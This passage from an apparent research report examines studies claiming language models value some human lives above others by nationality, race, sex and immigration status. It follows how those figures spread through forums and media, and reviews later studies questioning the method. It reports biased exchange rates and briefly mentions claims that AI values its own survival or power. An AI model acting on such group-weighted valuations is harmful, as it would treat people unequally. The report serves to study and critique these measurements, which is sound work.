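Arctotherium revived the exchange-rate findings in October, first by running the experiment on newer models. He used the researchers' own code and method but different groups of people, comparing races, sexes, religions and kinds of immigrant. In *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs*, Arctotherium (2025) explained that the CAIS paper was by then nine months old and that none of its models were close to the current frontier.

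| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 white lives equal 8 black lives or 5.9 South Asian lives | One man equals about two thirds of a woman |
| GPT-5 | Groups roughly equal, except that white people count for one twentieth as much | Women ahead of men, with a small premium for non-binary people |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Much the same as GPT-5 | Non-binary people first, then women, then men |
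| Grok 4 Fast | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |

The most extreme figures came from the questions on immigration. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 agents from ICE, the US agency that deports people. But DeepSeek V3.1 put native-born Americans first, with one worth more than four skilled immigrants.

These figures have the same weakness as the original ten to one. In the simple case where both curves have the same steepness and every variance is 0.5, a model that chose one immigrant over one agent 96% of the time would have a utility gap of about 1.77 between them. If the steepness is 0.2, meaning the model barely responds to the number of people, the exchange rate is e^(1.77/0.2), or about 7,000. If the steepness is 1, the same 96% gives a rate of about 6. A preference of 96% is strong and worth reporting, but the method isn't precise enough to support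 "7,000 times as valuable".

Arctotherium included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" in his test, two names for much the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked undocumented immigrants highest of all the groups and illegal aliens next to last. From the ratios he gave, one undocumented immigrant was worth somewhere between 40 and 70 illegal aliens. With GPT-5, the figure was about 11. A model with a settled view of what these people's lives are worth would not change it this much because of a label, so the test must have partly measured the connotations of words. Those connotations probably affect the results for other groups too, though nobody can say by how much without testing other names for them.

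One forum reader guessed that "mother" and "father" would score closer together than "women" and "men", and that Americans of German ancestry would score much higher than white people. These predictions would be easy to test, and confirming them would undermine many of the ratios about race.

Arctotherium called Grok 4 Fast the only truly egalitarian model and believed that xAI had made it so on purpose, because the result closely matched Elon Musk's views. He urged the company to publish its method. His guess may be right, but a match with Musk's views isn't evidence of a method. The same forum reader suggested that xAI might have trained the model to ignore the connotations of words, which would bring the ratios closer together without anyone aiming for equality between groups. Grok may also respond more strongly to the number of lives, which would make every ratio smaller.

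### Which criticisms travelled with the post

The day after Arctotherium's post appeared, someone copied its highlights, with his permission, to the forum where nostalgebraist had tested the CAIS code. The introduction mentioned that nostalgebraist, Järviniemi and others had criticised the original paper, but it did not name the MIT paper. The first critic in the comments argued that many of the old objections would also apply to the new results.

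A commenter went back and read the whole February exchange, where he found Mazeika's remark about reasoning. He took it to mean that "the whole effect disappears" in models that reason, which is a stronger claim than Mazeika's. He argued that any model that really decided who lives or dies would think about it first. Another user disagreed, saying that such decisions are most likely in war and medicine, which are both urgent, so people might well use a faster model and pass the difficult cases to a human. The first commenter answered that reasoning models were already very cheap and better at almost everything. Neither had the measurements that an organisation choosing a model for such work would want.

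A third commenter objected to Arctotherium's claim that the CAIS paper showed that models have coherent utility functions "and world models". He called this "basically a lie", saying the researchers had only shown that models answer some questions somewhat coherently in a limited setting. He was too harsh about the utility functions, which had predicted GPT-4o's choices very well. His objection to "world models", meaning a model's internal picture of how things work, was stronger because the experiments were about preferences.

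The same highlights, with the same note about critics, also appeared on a forum for effective altruists, where the discussion was less substantial. One reader found the models' growing consistency more surprising than the "gruesome ratios". Another asked a chatbot to assess the results, found the reply too enthusiastic, and had a second chatbot check it.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, somebody linked to Arctotherium's own post, without the note about critics. A copy of the page on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, preserves the seven comments from the first three hours. None of them mentions nostalgebraist's test or the MIT paper. One user, tensor, complained that the CAIS paper did not explain its questions properly. He had expected a model to be told that it could save only some of the people and that the rest would die. Nostalgebraist had run almost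 exactly that test eight months earlier. Another user suggested looking in the code, but tensor did so and still could not work out how the pieces fitted together.

The other comments on Hacker News were mixed. One user, who described his own politics as more or less "woke", found the biases ridiculous and almost certainly unintentional, and regretted having to rely on people like Musk for an egalitarian model. Another insisted that a model makes no trade-offs, because it has no opinions and would give different answers after different training. A third, palmotea, noticed the gap between "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant". He thought people hostile to immigration mostly use the first term and people sympathetic to it use the second. If so, a model trained on their writing would learn the attitude along with the word. That explanation is more plausible than any theory about what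 Anthropic's staff think of ICE.

### Four articles in seven weeks

The online magazine Pirate Wires gave Arctotherium's results their most prominent platform when it published the first article on 24 October 2025 under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". According to the subtitle, most models "massively prefer white men (and ice agents) to suffer more". This differs from the claim he had tested, since someone who would rescue a child before an old man doesn't want the old man to suffer. Arctotherium had written that none of the models assigned positive utility to the deaths of ICE agents.

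The second article, on 19 November, was about political affiliation. The third, *AI: Queer Lives Matter, Straight Lives Don't* (Arctotherium, 2025), was about sexual orientation and gender identity, and the fourth, on 10 December, was about Israelis and Palestinians. The magazine's introductions describe the questions as "thousands of moral dilemmas". Each option in a dilemma normally has a downside, and nostalgebraist had to add that downside.

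In November Arctotherium opened with an account of the CAIS paper that credits it with showing "coherent and transitive implicit utility functions and world models", the claim that the forum commenter had attacked in October. Arctotherium repeats almost the whole account in the December article, including that claim and the question about American military planners. Neither account mentions the rerun with the clearer question, the missing neutral option or the MIT paper. Lack of space can't have been the reason, because the note about the critics in the forum copy took only one short sentence.

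Both accounts also date the CAIS paper to 19 February, when the revised version appeared, instead of 12 February. The mistake is harmless, but it makes the copying easy to trace.

Arctotherium gave a new explanation of where the original chart came from. He wrote that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives about 20 times as highly as American ones, and that this result came from the "deaths" version of the question. Mazeika said the questions were about saving patients who would otherwise die, while nostalgebraist said the published chart used a version about saving patients that did not mention dying. So three people who knew the code well gave three different accounts of the question behind the most famous chart in the paper, which makes it hard to debate what the model's answers meant.

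Pirate Wires then shortened the story further in its *Year in Wires, 2025*. The blurb for the fourth article begins "research shows" and says that most large language models "would save the lives of palestinians" over those of Israelis. The models had only picked letters in a questionnaire, not made decisions that could save anyone.

The Slovak article on Statement changed the details as well as the emphasis. Arctotherium had reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one undocumented immigrant as much as almost seven skilled immigrants. Statement wrote that an illegal migrant had a value comparable to "seven stereotypically portrayed Mexicans" working on construction sites. It also called Musk a "true egalitarian", though Arctotherium had used similar words about the model.

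### What each audience rewarded

Votes and comments give a rough idea of what people on each site wanted to read. They are a poor basis for comparing the sites, which differ enormously in size and count votes differently.

| Where and when | What appeared | Recorded response | Earlier criticism included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety forum, February 2025 | The CAIS paper | A long thread, a rerun of the code and replies from Mazeika | The criticism began here |
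| Effective altruists' forum, undated link | The abstract of the CAIS paper | A score of 13 and no comments | No |
| The same two forums, October 2025 | Highlights of Arctotherium's post | A discussion of method on the first, a few remarks on the second | Yes, but without naming the MIT paper |
| Hacker News, October 2025 | Link to Arctotherium's post | 14 points and seven comments in three hours | No |
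| Pirate Wires, October to December 2025 | Four articles by Arctotherium | The magazine kept commissioning or republishing the series | Not in the accounts of the CAIS paper that open the November and 10 December articles |
| Hacker News, March 2026 | A comment quoting the MIT paper | No public vote count | Yes |

Fourteen points is a small score on Hacker News. An essay about jj, a tool for tracking changes to code, had 118 points after the same three hours. On the same page, a report that AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time had 371 points and 263 comments after seven hours. So the site did little to spread the ratios, at least at first.

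The AI safety forum rewarded long technical arguments, or at least attracted people willing to write them. By his own account, nostalgebraist spent quite a few hours running the code and writing up his objections. He got good results but had a frustrating conversation. Later posters cited his work in half a sentence, which helped only readers who followed the citation to a very long thread. Readers didn't see the citation at all when somebody linked to the original post instead of the copy.

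Pirate Wires had a different incentive. Each new pair of groups gave it a new article and headline, whereas a correction to the method would have applied to all four articles and produced only one, less interesting piece. This can happen without any cynicism on the magazine's part. Running the code on another category takes an afternoon or so and always produces a ranking, while testing whether the ranking means anything may not produce a headline.

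The MIT paper came up on Hacker News in March 2026, a year after its release. Someone had asked whether any AI company had ever responded to studies finding that models value some groups far more than others. The user magicalist replied with the paper's finding that GPT-4o valued all nationalities equally once it had a neutral option, and compared a model to a device for finishing stories. Such a device will complete a story about choosing between two groups, but the ending reflects which endings are common, and not necessarily what the device prefers.

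The comparison helps correct talk of secret loyalties, but it proves less than magicalist seems to think. If a model reliably finishes such stories in favour of one group, an employer who asks it to finish a story about job applicants has a problem, whatever we call the cause. The quotation from the MIT paper is stronger evidence because it reports a measurement, but it covers only GPT-4o and nationality, while the thread was about models in general. Nobody had yet shown that a neutral option would remove the ratios Arctotherium found for race in Claude or GPT-5.

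The same comment also renewed the complaint about the questions, thirteen months after nostalgebraist had raised much the same issue in asking about the notebook. magicalist had looked at the code and found comparisons involving deaths, terminal illnesses, wealth and happiness, but could not tell which of them had been used to calculate the exchange rates. magicalist also could not find the raw data or the appendix where the researchers had moved the exchange rates for the conference version.

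By then the CAIS researchers had themselves helped to keep the idea in circulation. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 AI Values Dashboard is based on the exchange-rate method and cites the original paper as its source. The dashboard now shows the exact wording of every question and lets anyone download the result for each pair, which would have quickly settled the argument about the notebook. On the front page, visitors can see which sports and Pokémon the AIs like most, alongside people, companies and countries, so CAIS evidently wants an audience beyond researchers.

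The dashboard's arithmetic is also safer. Its questions involve no quantities, so a flat curve can't inflate the results. It converts the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. A gap of 400 points means that the model is expected to pick the higher-ranked name ten times as often as the lower one. That ratio is a frequency of choice, so a headline claiming that one person is worth ten others would misreport it.

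However, the Center for AI Safety runs the tests with the models' extended reasoning turned off. Given what Mazeika told the forum about reasoning, the obvious next step would be to publish the rankings with it turned on.

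## What readers take from such coverage

No published study appears to have measured how coverage of the CAIS or MIT paper affected readers. The forum users who reran the CAIS code are not typical readers, since most people who see a headline about AI ranking human lives never open the paper, let alone its software. Better evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of news and from surveys of beliefs about AI. One educated reader also described in detail how he interpreted the CAIS claims.

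### Punya Mishra's conclusions

Punya Mishra, who wrote the blog post of 14 February 2025, is an education researcher and has studied bias in models that grade student essays, so he was better prepared for the CAIS paper than most people. He had just been trying out Tesla's self-driving system and had wondered what trade-offs lay behind each lane change. He wrote that until that day he had assumed people set the values behind such decisions, perhaps "some software engineer in Bangalore". The paper persuaded him that these values "emerge spontaneously".

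He correctly repeated the paper's ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives, and he understood that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable. But some of his other claims went further than the researchers' own. He wrote that models "would sacrifice" ten Christians to save one atheist, though in the questions behind that rate, saving one person never required another to die. He thought the model's ranking of countries might have developed independently of its training data, or even against it, whereas Mazeika and colleagues suspected that it came from the training data. He also called the preferences "rock-solid", but a week later the researchers were adding an appendix about models whose answers changed with the order of the options.

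He blamed "a handful of Silicon Valley companies" for running an experiment on humanity without its consent, and he asked for more research of the same kind. Neither reaction depends on the exact ratio, so a reader who had heard only that GPT-4o tends to favour some nationalities when it has to choose might reasonably have had both.

One post can't show how common such a reading was. Mishra said the paper, not a news story, changed his mind, so his case is evidence about the claims and only indirectly about the press. He also wrote before most of the criticism appeared. But if anything, his experience with biased models made the ratios more believable to him, because he thought they resembled his own findings.

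### Whether the article undoes the headline

Editors sometimes defend a strong headline on the grounds that the article underneath is accurate. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of that defence. Participants read factual articles and opinion pieces under headlines that were not false but emphasised a secondary point instead of the main one. The researchers then tested what readers remembered and what they inferred.

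Readers of factual articles could partly correct for a misleading headline, according to an account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). The headline made the article's details harder to recall. When one article described two opposing trends in burglary, readers better remembered the one in the headline. But their inferences "remained sound" because the mismatch was blatant enough for them to notice and correct for it. In opinion pieces, a misleading headline also distorted readers' inferences.

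*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* attributes a headline's lasting influence to an effect it calls an advance organizer, in which whatever people read first gives them a framework for the rest. Someone who has just read that burglaries are falling will sort the figures that follow into those that fit and those that don't. The headline on Statement, "Are AI models racist?", is of the questioning type and gives readers race as the framework.

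The result for factual articles is encouraging for a story like the one on AI Matters, which put an accurate text under the headline that AI has no values. Someone who reads on might reason correctly and still remember the headline a month later. But the experiment probably makes this case look better than it is, because anyone can see that "burglaries are up" conflicts with "burglaries are down". Readers can see that "AI has no values" conflicts with "existing evaluations may distort a model's cultural alignment" only if they already know that a bad measurement of something doesn't show that the thing is missing.

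An article can correct its headline only if it contains the correction. Statement's article doesn't, because its text also presents the ten-to-one rate as fact. Readers also have to see the article. Participants in the experiment were given it, but people on social media often see only the headline, and a growing number of people read AI-generated text instead. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 13% said they used chatbots to get news, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Nobody has repeated the burglary test with an AI summary in place of the headline.

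### When two studies seem to disagree

A reader who saw "AI has values" in February and "AI has no values" in April might have decided that the researchers didn't know what they were doing. Research on nutrition news, where newspapers have reported for decades both that coffee shortens lives and that it prolongs them, gives some reason to expect this reaction.

Rebekah Nagler, who studies health communication, analysed a survey of 631 Americans. InSight+ (2014) reports that 72% of them had medium or high exposure to contradictory information about four topics, including wine, fish and coffee. People who had come across more of it were more confused about what to eat and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. These beliefs were associated with doubts about advice that nobody disputes, such as eating vegetables and exercising. Because the survey was taken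 at one moment, it can't establish which came first. People who are already confused about food may notice contradictions more.

An experiment can settle that, and Nagler co-authored one in 2019. *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure* reports results from 901 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read contradictory news about carbohydrates and dietary fats, some read consistent news about them, and others read established health advice unrelated to diet or read nothing. Contradictory news produced more confusion than any of the alternatives. It also produced more "backlash", meaning negative feeling towards nutrition advice and research, than unrelated advice or no reading did.

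The comparison with consistent nutrition news matters most because it is the only one in which both groups read about the same subject. There, the researchers report a difference in confusion but not in backlash. The trial is therefore good evidence that contradictory stories confuse people, but weaker evidence that the contradiction itself makes them distrust scientists, since any news about fats and carbohydrates may be enough to irritate some people.

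Confusion isn't obviously a bad outcome here. A woman who has read both AI headlines and tells a pollster that she no longer knows what to think would be counted as confused, but she would be closer to the truth than someone who read only one and felt sure. In nutrition, confusion does harm when it makes people doubt well-established advice. On whether models have values, there is hardly any established advice to doubt, apart from the sensible precaution of checking a model before letting it rank people.

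### Describing a machine as a person

Critics have long worried that words such as "thinks" and "wants" lead the public to overestimate machines. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) tested part of this worry by showing 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with human terms for some people and without them for others. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product described in human terms. The combination of the kind of product and the kind of human trait attributed to it appeared to matter more.

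*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment so far. The researchers took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or purchases), and edited each set into two versions with the same content. For example, where one version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", referring to language models, the other says "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to test whether a single reading session can change anyone's mind at all. After dropping people who failed a comprehension test, the researchers had 815 participants, including 97 in the fifth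 group.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if there were an effect with how probable they would be if there were none. If a Bayes factor favours "no effect" by 4.83 to 1, someone who started out thinking both equally likely should end up about 83% sure that there is no effect (4.83 divided by 5.83). Researchers can therefore distinguish evidence that wording does nothing from a lack of evidence.

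| Outcome | Human wording against neutral wording, both technologies | The same, language models only | Change after reading about catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame placed on the AI itself | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Fear of losing control of AI | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Confidence in safety testing | Evidence of no effect | Evidence of no effect | Fell (Bayes factor 37) |
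| View of AI's impact on society | Evidence of no effect | Evidence of no effect | Became more negative (Bayes factor 147,324) |

The table covers four of the 13 outcomes. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" for 12 of the 13 and was inconclusive for the last. The researchers conclude that readers may respond more to what a text claims than to its style, which seems right for the two lower rows. The upper rows bear most on coverage of AI values, but for language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on whether human wording changes how much people blame the machine or fear losing control of it. Even the articles on catastrophe did not clearly change those two answers, so the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, or people's opinions may have been too firm to shift.

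There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to the CAIS paper. The sample passages that the researchers print are mild, with nothing as strong as "GPT-4o is selfish". The participants read several pages attentively rather than glancing at a headline. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and its users may react differently from everyone else, although random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair. The researchers also warn that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

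The biggest difficulty is that an editor can't make the CAIS headline neutral without changing its claim. An editor can swap "how they think" for "the mechanisms behind them" because both describe the same mystery. "AI values its own survival above human lives" has no neutral equivalent, because the human-sounding part is the claim. Mishra made roughly this point in his post when he asked what other vocabulary one could use for a stable pattern of preferences. One could write "It picks A more often than B", which suits the evidence better, but this changes the information readers get as well as the tone. Headlines about AI's values therefore probably affect readers more like the articles on catastrophe, which changed some opinions, than like the edited explainers, which mostly did not.

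### What people believe about AI minds

Large surveys seldom include questions about whether AI has values, goals or feelings. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and the questions it has released cover topics such as chatbots, privacy and regulation, but not this one. Pew has held back some questions for later release. The two survey waves reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) don't cover the subject either.

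Researchers with a special interest in AI minds have run surveys, though mostly about feelings or consciousness. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans in late 2024. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. A University of Waterloo press release, *Is AI conscious?*, describes a third study, with far higher figures. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 Americans a broader question for *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026). The closest question to one about values is in YouGov's *Survey* (2026), which polled 1,099 Americans that spring.

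| Source | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | "Believe that sentient robots/AIs exist" (as their report lists the item) | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Chance that AI now has "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving and feeling | Median 5%, average 16% (public) |
| University of Waterloo | Whether tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness" (as the release puts it) | About two thirds yes |
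| Verasight | Whether "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings" | 68% agree, 20% neutral, 12% disagree |
| YouGov | How much people trust AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all, 13% not sure |

Belief in machine feelings is a minority or majority view depending on the question, and the wording explains much of the difference. Respondents to the Verasight survey had no way to say that dogs have feelings but robots don't. The phrase "some degree" allows a yes from people who suspect machines have faint feelings but would answer "no" to a plain question. The "not sure" option matters too, because if everyone in the AIMS survey had been made to answer yes or no, the share of believers could have been anywhere from 17% to 55%. The MIT researchers found a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o a neutral option,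 and few people would conclude from the AIMS figures that Americans have no beliefs.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, and only 11% of them said that sentient AIs exist. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items, and the Prolific group saw less risk in AI. Hou and colleagues also recruited on Prolific, so their participants may have been less worried about AI than the public to begin with.

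Summaries can overstate survey findings, just as they can laboratory findings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* presents the organisation's 2025 surveys in many countries and reports that a third of people believe their AI might be conscious. According to Fast Forward's *Sigmund Droid*, the figure is 36.3%, and it counts people who felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". It would therefore include anyone who felt understood by a chatbot, whatever they think about consciousness. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, lists some of the experiences that participants cited. One, which 45 of them endorsed, was that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", which a decent spellchecker can also do.

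Two polls from September 2026 came closer to measuring the fear behind the CAIS headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. People can fear an agent that acts on its own without believing it has values, because it could also do harm by malfunctioning.

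None of these surveys covered the question the two papers raised, which is whether models have preferences that nobody gave them. The figures also can't show how the coverage affected public opinion, because the AIMS answers and those that Dreksler and colleagues collected date from 2024, before either paper existed, and the 2026 polls used different questions. Even a clear rise since 2024 would be hard to interpret. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that Americans already attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and many more people have talked to a chatbot since then.

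### What carries over from health and climate news

The finding about memory probably applies here too. It doesn't depend on the topic of burglary, and the gap between headline and study was at least as large for the MIT paper as for the articles in that experiment. People who saw the TechCrunch report or the Forbes headline probably remember "no values" or "survival" better than any qualification further down. The finding that readers still reason soundly applies less well, because it depended on readers being able to spot the mismatch themselves.

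Contradictory stories should confuse readers here too, but only those who saw both sides. Neither Statement nor Arctotherium's accounts in Pirate Wires mentioned the MIT paper, so many readers would have seen only one. Those readers are probably too certain of what they read, which the nutrition studies did not set out to measure. The backlash against nutrition research is an even worse guide, because people have heard conflicting advice about food for much of their lives and have to act on it several times a day. Two papers in two months that don't tell readers to do anything are much less likely to provoke a backlash.

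The usual lesson from climate news is to correct false balance by telling people how far scientists agree. That lesson hardly applies to AI values, because scientists have no such agreement on the subject. A newspaper that told readers what "scientists say" would have to pick a side.

Chatbot users can also judge a headline about AI against their own experience, whereas a coffee drinker can't feel her risk of cancer changing and depends on what she reads. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew. A man whose chatbot agrees with everything he says may find the MIT headline obvious, while a woman who feels that hers understands her may dismiss it. Personal experience could protect people from a bad headline, but it is a poor test of emergent values, because a single user doesn't see the thousands of answers behind the CAIS ranking or whether the answers change when the options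 are reordered.

Researchers can no longer find out what readers believed about AI values just before February 2025, but they could still run an experiment without much difficulty. They could randomly assign people to read the actual headlines, with or without the article, or a plain sentence such as "Made to choose, GPT-4o favours patients from some countries". They could then ask what the study found, whether AI has preferences of its own, and whether the reader would let a model sort applications for aid, with "not sure" among the answers. They would need to ask again some months later, because the burglary experiment suggests that much of the damage occurs in memory. Such follow-up is feasible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 people about AI in early 2026 and reached 93% of them again that summer.

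## Effects on later research

Researchers also read headlines and forum threads, and they can respond by rewriting a paper or running another experiment. Several did so after February 2025, but their reasons are harder to establish, because press attention, online criticism and scientists' routine checks of each other's results can all lead to the same study.

### Three versions of the CAIS paper

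Mazeika and colleagues posted the CAIS paper on 12 February 2025, revised it on 19 February and published a conference version in December. All three versions have the same abstract, so anyone who rereads only the abstract will conclude that the paper hasn't changed.

Only one revision has a documented cause. Mazeika told the forum that his team added the appendix on the order of the options after criticism on X. In the conference version of that appendix, Mazeika and colleagues look at pairs of outcomes where a model has no strong preference. In these cases, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stands for. Because the two models favor opposite letters, the pattern looks more like a default than an opinion about the outcomes.

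By 19 February, Mazeika and colleagues had also revised the preprint to drop its claim that models' preference for power gained without physical force grows with scale. They give no reason for this correction, and it has no obvious connection with the critics. The conference's reviewers can't have asked for it, because it came within a week of the first version, but a critic may have, or the researchers may have noticed the problem themselves.

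Mazeika and colleagues may have been responding to complaints when they moved the exchange rates to an appendix, but the NeurIPS limit on paper length would be enough to explain the move. The main text shrank from more than 17 pages to ten, and five other topics moved with the exchange rates, including how models weigh money now against money later. Mazeika and colleagues did not withdraw the finding, and they still write in a short summary in the main text that the exchange rates "reveal concerning biases".

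Mazeika and colleagues also made the paper more cautious by cutting a statement from the February version that models may develop utilities that "neither purely mirror training data nor follow simple rewards". That statement fit poorly with their own hypothesis that overlapping training data makes models' rankings alike. However, the conference version also adds a bolder claim, to have established "for the first time" that models have meaningful values, in the technical sense used in decision theory.

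The conference version has an appendix on limitations. It begins with the problem that the value of a piece of news depends on what a model already assumes. Mazeika had described the questions in much the same way on the forum in February, when nostalgebraist pressed him about them, so the forum may have shaped the appendix. But NeurIPS also asks authors whether they discuss their limitations, and the acknowledgments thank a named colleague and the anonymous reviewers for feedback without mentioning the forum.

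| Change | Where it appears | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix on the order of the options | Revision of 19 February | Criticism on X, according to Mazeika's account on the forum |
| Liking for non-coercive power no longer said to grow with scale | Revision of 19 February | None |
| Exchange rates in an appendix | Conference version | None |
| Comparison with random answers | Conference version | None |
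| Limitation about what a model already assumes | Conference version | None |
| Exchange rates for models that reason before answering | Neither | Mazeika had told the forum these results were coming soon |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Mazeika had said that reasoning brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", which would change how most people understood the ten-to-one figure, but the conference version doesn't include that result. It also includes no test with a question that states who dies, although nostalgebraist's rerun had shown how much that wording mattered. Public critics got a quick answer about the order of the options, but the published paper contains none about the ten-to-one figure, its most famous number.

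### Letting models decline to choose

Complaints about answer formats predate 2025. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes in phrasing shifted models' answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study. Their contribution was to apply the complaint to a result that had just become famous.

A January 2026 study of 24 models by Mahajan and colleagues cites the CAIS paper for the claim that value systems emerge as models grow and the MIT paper for the warning that forced choices produce artefacts. The use of neutral answers varied widely between model families. Llama models mostly kept choosing a side, one small Gemma model from Google chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, and Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers to nearly all the moral dilemmas. GPT-4o's switch to "No preference" in the MIT experiment is therefore weak evidence of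 what another model would do.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether more capable models choose actions that match their stated values more closely. When every question forced a choice, they found no such trend in the 16 models for which they had capability scores (a rank correlation of −0.2, which could easily be due to chance). When they allowed neutral answers to the questions about values and ranked the values by the remaining answers, the correlation rose to 0.58, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This result, which they found only after acting on the MIT group's criticism, modestly supports the CAIS group's belief that preferences become more meaningful as models improve. The evidence is thin, because a second measure of correlation on the same models gave 0.42, which could be due to chance, and the trend vanished when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers.

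Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions and ran the dilemmas again. The match between ranking and choices got worse in many models, and consistently so in the Claude models. The rankings may never have described what drove the choices, or a list of 16 priorities may just be hard to apply. Earlier work that the researchers cite favours the second explanation, since similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values and only about 4% with six.

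The dilemmas are more detailed than a choice between two phrases, but they are still hypothetical, so a model's decision about a sick child doesn't affect any real child.

### Offering a model what it prefers

The CAIS rankings would matter much more if models put extra effort into getting what they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman designed their writing competition to test whether models do this. They ranked outcomes separately for each model, then took one from the top third of its ranking, such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country, and one from the bottom third. The model did the same task once for each outcome, and nothing else in the prompt changed.

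Three judges compared the two texts in both orders, and the majority decided. The result was nearly even, with a margin of error from 48.7% to 53.6% even after 8,400 comparisons, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not one of two or three percentage points. The preferred cause did not reliably produce better writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

A result like this could simply mean that the test was too blunt, so much of the paper deals with that possibility.

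| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked cause against low-ranked cause | 51.2% |
| Highly ranked cause against a standard prompt with one generally good cause | 48.6% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly have written better, because urging them helped. For example, urging made their incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred cause added fewer than two words. Zhou and Ackerman also found that a bigger gap in utility between the two causes made no difference, and that letting the models reason before writing essays did not help.

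Ackerman presented the results on the same forum where readers had criticized the CAIS paper in detail, and they raised several objections, including that a model can probably tell that the sponsor doesn't exist. He replied that harmful causes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a model trained to avoid anything to do with bioweapons may write badly when it sees the word, whether or not it believes in the sponsor.

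Another reader wondered whether developers' training for quality had removed the link between what a model prefers and how well it writes. The effect of urging shows that quality had not reached its ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the link was removed, because companies train models to follow instructions such as urging, not to work harder for causes they rank highly. Testing models before the training for quality might help, though Ackerman saw no reason to expect a different result.

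A third objection was that nobody had run the experiment on people. A good translator presumably puts the same effort into work for a charity she admires as for one she finds silly, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no preference between them. She might well give more of her own money to the one she admires. Effort on a set task is only one way people show a preference, and professional habits tend to hide preferences there.

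The choice of tasks also limits the result. Ackerman explained that they had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where urging made no difference, and then looked for tasks where it did. This was sensible, because a task on which a model always performs at its best can't reveal motivation. But the finding covers only a few kinds of writing by seven models, none of them among the most advanced. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences might drive behaviour in settings they did not test. Still, the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the models' essays, and anyone who claims that the CAIS rankings are goals now has to explain that result.

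### Advice, task choices and games

Preferences may show more clearly in what a model recommends than in how hard it works. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In February 2025, Olli Järviniemi had written on the forum that charity comparisons were one place where a real willingness to trade lives should appear. The donation finding suggests that such comparisons are a good test, but it doesn't establish that any model discounts Americans at ten to one.

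A forum reader also pointed Ackerman to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers let models choose between two tasks and found that the choices matched the motivation the models reported. Ackerman answered that when a model reports liking a task, it may just be predicting that it will do the task well. His own experiment avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

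*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict what would happen in the last round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model ended up with. For the partner's money and the state of the environment, accuracy depended on the game and the model. Answers to a questionnaire can evidently help predict behaviour, but accuracy in one setting doesn't guarantee accuracy in another.

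This also makes the writing competition less reassuring. If a model's answers are a poor guide to its conduct, it may behave worse than they suggest as well as better.

### What prompted the new studies

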